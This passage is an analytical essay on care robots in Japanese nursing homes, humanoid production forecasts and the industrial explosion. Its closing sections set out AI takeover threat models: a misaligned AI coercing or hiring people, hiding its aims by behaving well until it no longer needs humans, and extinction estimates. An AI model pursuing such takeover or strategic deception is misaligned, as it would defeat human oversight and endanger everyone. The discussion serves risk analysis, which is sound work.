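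If she says "no", she may be in pain, cold, embarrassed, or convinced that the carer is a stranger, and each calls for a different response. Or she may say nothing and stiffen. A camera could detect a grimace and a force sensor could detect the stiffening, but interpreting them takes knowledge of people in general and of this woman. An AGI could probably do much of this, since an experienced nurse watching by video could. But that nurse couldn't feel her muscles tighten, so a system that could do all remote work might still miss what a carer notices by touch.

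Engineers can program a robot to stop when it meets more than a set force. In a factory, stopping usually makes the robot safe. But if a robot stops while lifting a woman for a bath, she isn't safe hanging in a sling above a wet floor. Someone has to decide whether to lower her, take her back to bed or carry on. The carer may also have to decide whether to give up on the bath for the day. If the woman has refused a bath for four days and has a sore that needs cleaning, the carer must weigh her health against her right to refuse.

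Calling for help is the easiest part to automate, and a bed sensor that sends an alert when someone gets up already does it. But staff will learn to ignore the alerts if too many are false, and an alert is useless if nobody is free to come.

Trust is the hardest part to assign to a machine. A robot could earn some trust by being gentle and predictable every time. But the woman lets the carer undress her partly because she knows the carer's face and voice, and it isn't clear that a robot could replace someone she knows.

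### The case for waiting, and the reply

The argument that care must wait for AGI starts with the fact that these parts happen together. The carer watches the woman's face during the lift and adjusts the lift in response, so nobody can hand the lifting to a machine and do the judging later. Unusual situations are also common in care, because residents differ in their illnesses, medicines and habits, and each of them changes from day to day. Engineers therefore can't remove the unusual cases as they can in a warehouse. Mistakes may be irreversible, and a 1% failure rate would mean a bad lift about every seven weeks for someone who needs two lifts a day. A robot that has to cope with all this alone would need nearly all of human judgement, which suggests AGI.

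The last step goes too far, because it may be possible to build a system with good judgement about care and little else. Waymo's cars cope with unpredictable people, though they can't draft contracts. The comparison is imperfect, since a car can usually pull over when a situation is unclear, while a robot halfway through lifting someone has no equally safe way to pause. AGI alone wouldn't be enough for care work, because it doesn't include the dexterity to place a sling.

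The more practical reply is that the argument applies only to a robot left alone with a resident. If staff stay in charge, a lifting aid can reduce the strain on their backs, a monitor can watch the beds at night, and a robot can fetch clean towels without touching anyone. None of these machines has to understand why the woman said "no". If this reply is right, limited robots should make care work easier without replacing many carers. Japan has used such robots long enough to check whether this is true.

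### Robots and staff in Japanese nursing homes

Japan's government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. The work is hard on the back and pays little. In 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. From 2015, some prefectures subsidised care robots, typically paying half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot.

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses these subsidies to estimate how robots affected staffing in 857 nursing homes in 2017. Directly comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because a well-run home might both buy robots and find it easier to hire. The researchers therefore used the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise per nursing home, which ranged from none to just over one. If those plans affected staffing only by leading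 homes to buy robots, the researchers can estimate the robots' effect from the staffing differences associated with the plans. This assumption is more believable because prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets beforehand.

About 26% of the homes had a robot. Monitoring robots, which alert staff when a resident has fallen or left the bed, were in 14.9% of homes. Lifting aids, including ones that the carer wears, were in 7.7%, and bathing robots were in only 2.9%. This roughly fits the reply's prediction that machines are most common where they need the least judgement. But it also means much of the evidence concerns bed monitors, which hardly count as embodied AI.

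In the direct comparison, homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff. The estimate based on subsidies was 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. All of the increase was in workers on flexible contracts, who often work part-time and get fewer benefits. Managers of homes with robots were less likely to call staff retention a problem. Wages were similar in homes with and without robots.

The size of the staffing effect is hard to believe. The average home had 42 care workers and 8 nurses, so the estimates imply that a few machines, cheap enough for a $1,000 subsidy to matter, led it to employ about 12 more care workers and 3 more nurses. This may be partly because the survey counted people, not hours. A home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers would appear to have more staff, even if residents got no more care. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether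 total hours of care rose or fell. Their study is decent evidence that early care robots didn't lead homes to employ fewer people, but it doesn't show how much labour the robots saved.

In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), three of the same researchers, found a much smaller link. They used later surveys, from 2020 and 2022, which asked homes what tasks their robots did. Doubling a home's monitoring robots from the average of 7.7 was associated with about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses, according to their summary for the Cato Institute. Homes that adopted more robots also lost fewer staff, restrained residents less and had fewer cases of bed sores. As robots took on more of the lifting and monitoring, carers spent more of their effort on tasks that depend on human contact. These are correlations, so better management could explain some of them.

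However, homes with more mobility robots, which help residents move about, had more falls. The residents who fell may simply have been the ones well enough to try walking. Another possible cause is who controls the robot. A trained carer decides when to use a hoist, but a resident with poor balance or failing memory may decide for herself when to use a mobility robot. If so, the finding supports keeping staff in charge and shows how a limited robot can do harm when they aren't.

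### What the robots added to the work

James Wright, who studies technology and care, spent seven months in a Japanese home with 37 care staff and 80 residents, most of whom had dementia or a serious physical disability. The home was trying out a lifting robot called Hug, a robotic seal called Paro, and Pepper, a humanoid that led recreation. In his 2019 article, Wright concluded that the robots gave carers more tasks, took some of the skill out of their work and raised the home's costs. In AAGE's interview *Relatives and Robots*, he said the home's attempts to introduce them had failed. Managers and staff elsewhere told him that homes had largely stopped using their robots within a few months.

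The extra work was mundane. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright as saying that the robots "themselves required care". Staff had to move, clean and start up the robots, explain them repeatedly to residents, watch them in use and put them away.

This seems to contradict a January 2020 survey by Eggleston and colleagues of more than 700 nursing-home managers, in which over 85% agreed that lifting robots reduce the physical burden on workers. Both findings could be right, because a hoist can reduce the strain on a carer's back and still take longer than lifting by hand. Managers also don't have to fetch the robot themselves. And Wright's home was testing two social robots and a lifting machine, not the monitors that were most common elsewhere. In a government survey of workers who had used monitors, 42% said the devices reduced their psychological burden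 and 32% said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. These gains are useful, but fewer than half of the workers reported either one.

Wright's study counts more heavily against the robots he watched than against more intelligent ones. A robot that could find its own way to the bedroom, explain itself patiently and return to its charger would spare staff several of the chores he lists. To that extent, his fieldwork supports waiting for better AI. Watching the robot in use would probably be the last chore to go, because staff can stop only when they trust its judgement. Navigation and conversation don't require AGI, so robots could become much less of a nuisance before they are safe to leave alone with a resident.

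Wright also suggested that robots might make it easier for care homes to employ migrant carers, by reducing the need for language skills and local knowledge, while lowering the status of the work. Eggleston and colleagues tested the part about hiring and found that homes with robots were more likely to have hired immigrants, but the link disappeared when they used the subsidies to isolate the robots' effect.

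### Whether companion robots help

Most research on care robots concerns company and conversation rather than lifting or washing. Of the 69 studies in *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities*, a scoping review, 60 examined social robots and only six robots that assist with physical tasks. *Effectiveness and usability of care robots in supporting older adults* reports a search for studies on frail people published up to April 2025, which found only nine. The physical parts of the bed-to-bath task therefore have the least evidence.

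Trials of social robots test whether a limited machine can provide some of what a relationship does. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants, including older adults and children. They pooled results for seven outcomes and measured effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 moderate. The average effect was 0.20 for depression and 0.15 for quality of life, and neither was statistically significant. Only neuropsychiatric symptoms, the disturbances of mood and behaviour that often accompany dementia, improved significantly, by 0.44, but removing a single trial made that result non-significant in five cases out of six.

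Among reviews limited to people with dementia, *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* found no significant benefit for depression or quality of life, while *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* (2025) reported lasting benefits for neuropsychiatric symptoms and social health. Kim and Jeon's one positive result was also for neuropsychiatric symptoms, which narrows the apparent disagreement. The fairest reading is that social robots may calm some people with dementia, but that nobody has shown they relieve depression.

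The trials provide little evidence about the latest AI. Kim and Jeon searched the literature up to April 2026, but the trials they included date from 2015 to 2024, and many of the robots in this field, such as Paro, don't talk. A robot that could hold a real conversation and remember it a week later might do better, or it might unsettle people who can't tell what it is. Kim and Jeon conclude that care robots should add to human care, not replace it.

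### Whether people are owed human care

Some people would not want an AGI with excellent hands to do the bed-to-bath task, even if it could do every part as well as the best carer. Earlier research summarised in *Assimilation of socially assistive robots by older adults* found that older people were open to robots for chores and handling objects but preferred humans for personal care, including dressing and bathing. Eggleston and colleagues cite studies that found a similar distinction among nursing staff, who welcome help with heavy work but worry more about robots that bathe residents, feed them or keep them company.

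These preferences may change, since few of the people asked had encountered a robot that could bathe someone well. They will also differ from person to person. A man who is ashamed to have a stranger wash him, for example, might prefer a machine. So the evidence on what people want is a reason to offer a choice, which requires that a human carer be available.

A stronger objection is that society owes frail people human care, however good the alternative. On this view, part of what a carer gives is the attention of someone whose own body can also fail and who could have spent the time elsewhere. A woman bathed by a machine might reasonably conclude that nobody thought her worth half an hour. A more intelligent robot wouldn't resolve her complaint, because she objects to being bathed by a machine, however well it does the work. Another worry is that a person with dementia is being deceived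 if she takes comfort from a robot because she believes it is alive.

The objection is persuasive about company, but much less so about lifting. Nobody seems to be wronged when a hoist does the lifting instead of a carer. If there were an absolute duty to provide human care, somebody would also have to carry it out, and at present that work is done by badly paid workers, some of whom leave because of back pain. Where there aren't enough of them, a resident who refuses the robot may get a hurried carer or wait a long time.

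Physical care and company are hard to separate, because the woman's longest conversation of the day may be during her bath. If a robot takes over the bath, she keeps that conversation only if the home gives a carer time to sit with her. Lee and colleagues found that carers moved towards tasks involving human contact, which suggests that robots can do the physical work while people provide the company. But every home in the 2017 study was non-profit by law, and a company under pressure to cut costs might use the time a robot saves differently.

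## How soon robots would follow general intelligence

If AGI arrives before good robots, it could help design, train and control them. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks robots would then follow within a few years. He set out his argument in July 2026 and summarised it in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

The argument has three premises. An AGI that can do remote work can also learn to run machines. Existing machines, or ones that ordinary engineering could produce, can physically do most of the tasks. And factories could build enough of these machines within a few years. None of these premises requires new science or superintelligence.

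Binder focuses more on heavy industry than on homes. He worked out what an economy would need if its main business were building more factories, machines and robots. He started from the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other, then replaced the human workers with robots and computer chips. He left out waiters, teachers and carers, because a robot factory doesn't depend on them. He sorted the remaining labour by what an AGI would need to do it.

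| Kind of task | Share of labour | What an AGI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, coordination and tasks that disappear | Over half | No body |
| Operating vehicles, cranes and similar machines | 6% | Sensors and access to the controls |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% | Sensors, some of them on drones |
| Manual work | 33% | Arms, grippers and mobile bodies |

About half of the manual work is in factories, where engineers can standardize tasks. Another 32% is outdoor work such as construction. The other 18% is maintenance and repair, which is harder because breakdowns differ and the faulty part may be in a cramped space. Binder made this classification himself and judged construction as a whole rather than task by task. He also left out care work, so even if he is right, there could be millions of robots building factories and none that can safely bathe a person.

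### Whether an AGI could run the machines

People can usually operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months. Binder expects an AGI to learn at least as quickly, because an AI that can do all remote work must already be able to react in real time, predict how things will move and learn on the job. Current models' trouble with dishwashers doesn't refute this, because those models aren't AGI.

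The premise is partly true by definition, though. Operating a crane from a distance is remote work, so a system that couldn't learn to do it would fall short of AGI. The harder case is a system that can do nearly all office work but can't control a machine. Binder thinks such a system is possible but unlikely. It looks more likely than he thinks, because AI has reached research-level mathematics with very little physical skill. Robots could lag far behind such a system.

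Speed seems a smaller problem. Binder expects a smaller controller to handle fast movements for a large model, as in Figure's robots. Most grasps and adjustments last a second or two, so robots could practise enormous numbers of them, either with a fleet of arms or in a good simulator.

Eric Jang argued in 2024, when he led AI at 1X, that AGI without a body and AGI in robots would arrive at roughly the same time because they pose the same engineering problems. Ordinary software can rely on data arriving intact, but a robot can't know what will happen when it touches something, or even whether it managed to flip a light switch. Jang pointed out that AI without a body faces similar uncertainty once it deals with customers or orders someone a taxi. Both have to recognise when they are likely to fail, foresee the results of an action and learn from experience. He thought the hardware was ready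 and that researchers had already published the necessary ideas.

Jang was right that remote work and robotics share these problems. But solving them wouldn't supply the recordings of physical contact that robots lack, and since he wrote, AI has improved more at reasoning than at physical tasks. His prediction could still come true if the last remote jobs, such as managing a difficult client, take as long to automate as housework. Even then, companies would still have to manufacture the robots.

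Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubts that an AGI would know enough to run industry. He debated this with Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* in the magazine Asterisk. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which setting prevents a particular fault on a particular machine.

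Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that a generally intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first reply is stronger for chip factories than for the thousands of obscure suppliers behind them, where there is less money to be made. For those suppliers, her argument relies on general-purpose robots that learn many tasks at once, as language models learned coding and essay writing together. Lee's example also assumes that all the workers disappear overnight. If AGI took over their work gradually, they would still be there to answer questions about it.

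### Whether robot hands are good enough

Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1990 that intelligence must be grounded in physical experience, is the best-known sceptic about robot hands. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he notes that the human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes a test at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

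Brooks doesn't expect more data to solve the problem. AI learned to recognise speech and images only after engineers had spent decades developing ways to record and transmit sound and pictures without losing what people need to hear and see, and he says nobody has done the same for touch. Companies that train robots on videos of people's hands record the movements but not the forces. In September 2025 Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

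Binder accepts that robot hands are worse than human ones but thinks this matters little for industry. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers on a cable and almost no sense of touch. A machine also doesn't need to grip a screwdriver if engineers can mount one on its arm. The match test supports both men, because the woman became much clumsier but still lit the match. But she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, so the test doesn't show what someone could do without that feedback.

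Adding touch sensors is probably easier than learning what to do with their signals. According to Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?*, the company Sharpa makes a robot hand with more than 1,000 touch sensors per fingertip, about as many as Brooks gives for a human fingertip. Yet Sharpa is cautious about claiming general dexterity.

Brooks and Binder also discuss different situations, so both could be right. Brooks means today's humanoids, trained by today's methods to replace people in workplaces built for people, whereas Binder means an AGI that can use any kind of machine and redesign the workplace around it. Touch matters most for work that Binder himself considers unsolved, such as routing floppy cables through a car or fastening a connector behind a panel by feel. He guesses that a few per cent of the tasks are beyond today's machines.

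Touch matters far more in care work, because the people being handled can't be redesigned to suit the robot. Brooks adds that walking humanoids are dangerous when they fall, because they keep their balance by pumping energy into their legs, and a robot twice as tall needs about eight times as much. He advises staying at least three metres away from a full-size one. Robots in a nursing home would have to work closer to residents than that, but the risk to bystanders doesn't arise in a factory without people. After AGI, useful robots would therefore probably arrive in factories well before nursing homes.

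### Repair and the last 1% of the work

Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first humanoid robot with human abilities and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, and he doubts that robots will soon last or repair themselves nearly as well. He says a humanoid whose elbow motor wears out after a week wouldn't be economical. His scepticism comes partly from reporting on Starship, which makes small delivery robots that drive along pavements. Six years before the debate, he wrote that these robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he doesn't think the hardware needed any breakthrough.

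Cotra thinks poor control holds humanoids back more than poor bodies do. If so, factories can start mass-producing bodies before the AI is ready to use them. Lee's example of a worn-out elbow also matters less if robots are as profitable as Binder expects. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. It would do about $5,000 worth of work a week, so even weekly breakdowns would be tolerable if each repair were quick and cost much less than that. But the calculation assumes that the robot works at human speed and leaves out electricity, computing and installation. At a third of human speed, a week's work would be worth about $1,700, and a weekly repair could easily cost that much.

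Lee also expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 99% of a job, with a person doing the rest. Someone still has to carry parts to the robot or repair it. If the economy needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Binder replies that leftover tasks slow growth less than people think. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, because automation would free them from the other 19. Similarly, if people did only Lee's last 1%, production could grow a hundredfold.

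The last 1% is therefore a strong reason to doubt self-sufficient AI but a weak reason to doubt rapid growth. However, Binder's calculation assumes that workers can move to wherever the remaining tasks are. If an accountant in Ohio loses her job to AI, step-by-step instructions from an AI would help with her lack of skill, but she would still live far from the Chilean mine.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance that it comes within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. The date matters for the risk of AI takeover because an AI that still needed millions of human workers couldn't do without humanity. The two disagree about AI as well as robots. Cotra expects AI to become much more intelligent over the decade, and she allows that superintelligent systems might use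 tiny, partly biological machines instead of ordinary robots.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly 300% higher than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). But over 60% of the robots went to entertainment, research and data collection, compared with 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Lee had in mind cheap, reliable robots that take over real work, so the rise is only weak evidence against him. Cotra would rather track how many people it takes to keep AI running, from mines to power stations. She guesses that it now takes tens of millions, and says someone should map this properly.

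### How fast factories could build humanoids

Analysts disagree about how many humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone, which it said was 97% of the world total. By the committee's figures, worldwide shipments would reach about 82,000 for the whole year if the second half matches the first.

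Counts of humanoid robots differ partly because definitions of "humanoid" differ. EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) reports that the consultancy Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000, including small, wheeled and pre-programmed models. Only 6,000 of these were full-size humanoids with embodied AI.

The starting number matters less than the rate of growth. Suppose demand reached 100 million humanoids a year, roughly the world's output of motor vehicles. Production would have to grow from 82,000 a year by a factor of about 1,200, which is about ten doublings.

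| Output in 2026 | Doublings to reach 100 million a year | Doubling every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82,000 (broadest count) | About 10 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 50,000 (Counterpoint's projection) | About 11 | 5.5 years | 11 years | 22 years |
| 12,000 (full-size humanoids only) | About 13 | 6.5 years | 13 years | 26 years |

Recent growth has been close to the rate in the fastest column. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that output doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. They call this pace anomalous because the numbers were tiny and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. IDC forecasts more than 750,000 robots a year by 2030, which implies that output will double about every 12 months from IDC's present count. I-Connect007 reports that the research firm Berg Insight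 expects 26 million a year by 2040, which implies doubling about every 17 months.

Forecasts of humanoid shipments have been too low so far. Berg Insight forecast shipments of 16,000 humanoids for all of 2026, but Counterpoint counted more than that in the third quarter alone, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 14,000 to 28,000 and then to 50,000 within six months, as Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026) reports. By contrast, Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid, told Forbes that there could be at least 100 million humanoids by 2031. Even from the broadest count, yearly output would have to quadruple five years in a row to reach that number.

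The parts most likely to run short are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into enough force to move a limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that makers could build about 500,000 humanoids a year if they used every suitable reducer now produced. Building a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China, and usually two years or more in the West. If demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots had become able to do most manual work, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. To reach that higher range, production would have to double about every eight or nine months from the broadest count for 2026. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years of AGI, which is faster, but not drastically.

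Counting doublings doesn't account for demand or for how long robots last. Laboratories and theme parks won't buy 100 million robots a year, so growth has to come from robots doing useful work, which depends on their hands and control. At 100 million a year, the number of working robots would level off at a billion if each lasted ten years, but at only 100 million if each lasted one. An AGI wouldn't need a humanoid for most jobs, though. It could also use industrial arms, excavators and wheeled robots, and factories already make about 570,000 robot arms a year.

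Another omission is price. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks argues that robots won't get cheaper the way computers did. Engineers could halve the current in a circuit about 22 times and the circuit still worked, but a robot that lifts boxes needs strong parts. He thinks robots might eventually cost a quarter as much as they do now. This is a good argument against forecasts of robot labour at pennies an hour, but Binder's argument holds at about today's prices. According to Koetsier, the average price of a humanoid fell by about a fifth in a year, from around $37,000 to just under $30,000, compared with 3% a year in the past trend that Anthropic used. A shift towards smaller models may explain some of the fall.

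### The industrial explosion

Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility that robots will build robots. If robots built robots, more robots would mean more factories, which would make still more robots. This could lead to very fast physical growth, called an industrial explosion. In Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect this growth to start later than the rapid growth of machine intelligence and to be slower at first.

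Davidson and Hadshar expect the later start because physical tasks are more varied than the work of AI research, records of them are scarcer, and physical objects cause practical problems that software doesn't. They expect slower growth partly because robot technology improves more slowly. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They guess that the equivalent doubling for robots takes between one and four years. Robots also take longer to copy. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies immediately, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make millions.

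The first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages is AI-directed human labour, in which workers wear cameras and microphones so that AI can coordinate the whole site. They estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, while people who had lost office jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplying the three gives a twelvefold rise in physical output, which they round down to tenfold.

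The estimate for organisations seems the weakest, because it comes from comparing the best firms with the average. The best firms may owe part of their lead to location or brands, which other firms can't copy by following advice. But the order is plausible, since this stage needs no new machines. Lee accepts that AI could in theory run a society by directing people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

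In the second stage, robots replace the workers and factories run themselves. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could then double about once a year. The most recent doubling took six years. One of their methods starts from US manufacturers' buildings and machines, which are worth about two years of those manufacturers' output. At that rate, the buildings and machines could reproduce themselves in roughly two years, or one if AI ran them better and through the night. Growth would then speed up, because robots get cheaper to make with experience.

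The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things and copy themselves. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can. Fruit flies show that such growth is physically possible for something with a brain, but not that anyone could build robots that multiply that fast and can also make heavy equipment such as excavators.

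Binder also estimates that output would double about once a year, or in less than two years allowing for construction delays. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, since extra factories are of little use without extra workers. An economy that could manufacture its workers could reinvest nearly everything. Even if it reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months. Growth would be slower at first because few automated factories exist yet. Binder estimates that if AGI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

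The agreement on one year is weaker support than it looks, because both estimates rely on how quickly American industry could reproduce its own capital, an approach Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for helping to suggest. Both also calculate what a fully automated economy could do. Moorhouse interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and the person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it is. Binder does give one reason to think it likely. He expects attempts to forbid it to fail, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be vastly richer than its neighbours. His industry tables provide no evidence for this political prediction.

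## How the order affects the risk of AI takeover

An industrial explosion would also end AI's dependence on human workers. That dependence gives some protection against an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems (ones that act against their developers' intentions) seize effectively all power from humanity. The order in which general intelligence and robots arrive affects how long this protection lasts and how capable AI will be when it ends.

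### Self-sufficient AI and AI production supremacy

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone to forecast. AI would be self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first, robots might only have to keep the electricity on and repair the data centres, while the AI made room for more copies by improving its own software. Eventually the robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

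The milestone depends on deployment as well as capability. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them, the milestone probably would not have been reached. Cotra considers this an advantage of her definition, because she expects companies to automate the AI supply chain within a couple of years of being able to. If she is wrong, AI could have every ability it needs and still depend on people for much longer.

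Cotra later defined a stronger milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She distinguished three levels of automation and applied them to AI production, which covers everything from power plants to chip factories. Suppose the industry makes 100 million chips a year. If all the people left today, it would make none. At "adequacy", the machines could continue alone, but would make perhaps only 2 million. At "parity", output would fall further if the AI systems disappeared than if the people did. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, because they would only get in the way, as a human partner now does when working with a chess computer.

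Cotra expects that when AI achieves production supremacy, it will also be superior at any physical task with a clear result, such as mining ore or blowing something up. By then, she writes, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

AI that is barely self-sufficient is close to adequacy. In the example, it would survive without people but lose 98% of its chip production, so it would still have a strong reason to keep people alive. The protection people get from being useful would therefore fade gradually as AI moved from self-sufficiency to supremacy.

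### How many people AI needs

A shortage of robots arguably protects humanity because an AI would need people, tens of millions of them by Cotra's guess, to keep it running. If it killed them, it would soon stop running, so an AI that wants to keep running and understands its situation has to keep them alive. The protection is temporary because robots could gradually take over those people's jobs.

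Cotra's measure, the number of people AI still needs, shows how much of this protection is left. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discussed numbers from a thousand to hundreds of millions. Cotra argued that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it could take over with the help of a small group that it had coerced or that had willingly changed sides. A thousand workers could live on one guarded site with several years' food, whereas ten million would live in many countries, need their own farmers and doctors, and be able to strike. People could therefore lose their protection well before the number reached zero.

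Besides the number of people, Cotra considers whether they need special expertise or could simply follow an AI's directions. A hundred engineers who are the only people who know how to repair a chip-making machine may protect humanity better than a hundred thousand porters, because an AI could replace the porters with anyone who can follow instructions through an earpiece. Lee thinks even a society run this way would need tens of millions of people.

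The number of people needed also depends on how much AI they have to keep running. Cotra's guess covers all of today's AI systems. An AI planning a takeover might manage for a few years with a handful of data centres and a stock of spare chips, which far fewer people could maintain. Once the chips wore out, it would need most of the supply chain again, unless it had built robots by then.

Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research, robots are common, and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers can be replaced. Measurement will be both most important and most difficult during this period.

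### Whether a takeover needs robots

Cotra thinks AI would have to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, but that it could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while people still did essential physical work. Human rulers have always depended on their subjects in this way. If an AI controlled the weapons, the money and the communications, most power-station workers would probably keep going to work, if only because their families need electricity too. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on neglected areas of AI safety, overstates Cotra's view by crediting her with the claim that any durable takeover requires self-sufficiency.

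Some people might help an AI willingly. The research note describes people who came to believe that an AI system was sentient and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. These cases show that AI can attract individual followers, but not that it could recruit enough of them to staff a mine. An AI with money wouldn't need followers, though, because it could hire contractors who didn't know who was paying them.

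*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence could also rely on human infrastructure until it had something better. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biological technology. Such laboratories could produce the tiny, partly biological machines that Cotra considers possible. If these machines could copy themselves, a shortage of humanoid robots would do little to delay their spread.

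This is the most serious gap in the argument, but it requires superintelligence, and how quickly it could happen depends on how many experiments the work would take. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra placed the view that nanotechnology would arrive almost immediately at one extreme of a range. Others who worry about AI expect intermediate stages first. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up research most where reasoning and simulation are enough, as in computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Inventing a self-copying biological machine would probably involve both kinds of research. If the experiments took years, the AI would need laboratories and technicians all that time, and somebody might notice what they were making.

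Dependence on humans also restrains an AI only if it wants to survive and correctly judges how dependent it is. An AI that overestimated how automated its supply chain was might cause a pandemic and then shut down a few months later.

### Takeover without extinction

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of resulting in human extinction. In the other cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. Together these figures imply an expected death toll of about half of everyone alive. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

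Greenblatt attributes most of the extinction risk, about 15 percentage points, to industrial expansion. Factories and robots could multiply until they made the planet uninhabitable, even if the AI had no hostility toward people. Most of the rest comes from AI killing people to gain or keep power, or because it wants them dead. He thinks survival is more likely than extinction because keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, so an AI that cared about people even slightly might do it. No experiment could settle how likely an AI is to care that much. One reader replied that the chance was no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction far more likely than Greenblatt estimates.

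By Greenblatt's breakdown, a shortage of robots does more to prevent extinction than to prevent takeover, because the largest cause of extinction requires an enormous number of machines. The shortage could either raise or lower the number of deaths during the takeover itself. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people, since it would find it harder to win otherwise. But he also notes that an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a time, and an AI without robots would need those allies more.

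Survival wouldn't mean that people had kept control. They could live for centuries under an AI that they had no means of removing.

### If intelligence comes first

If general intelligence came first, AGI would have few robots to control at the start. For some years, AI might plan better than any person while people still ran the power stations. If its developers discovered during those years that it was misaligned, they would have a good chance of shutting it down.

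An AI without robots would depend on people to keep it running, but they would have to discover that it was a threat before they shut it down. They would have little reason to cut the power to a data centre that seemed to be curing diseases. An AI that understood its dependence on people would also have a reason to behave well until it no longer needed them, so several years of good behaviour would be weaker evidence of good intentions than they appeared.

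If general intelligence came first, robots would follow quickly, and AI would design many of the machines and factories. People would find it harder to check designs they hadn't made and might not understand. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a faster industrial explosion would allow AI to overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure.

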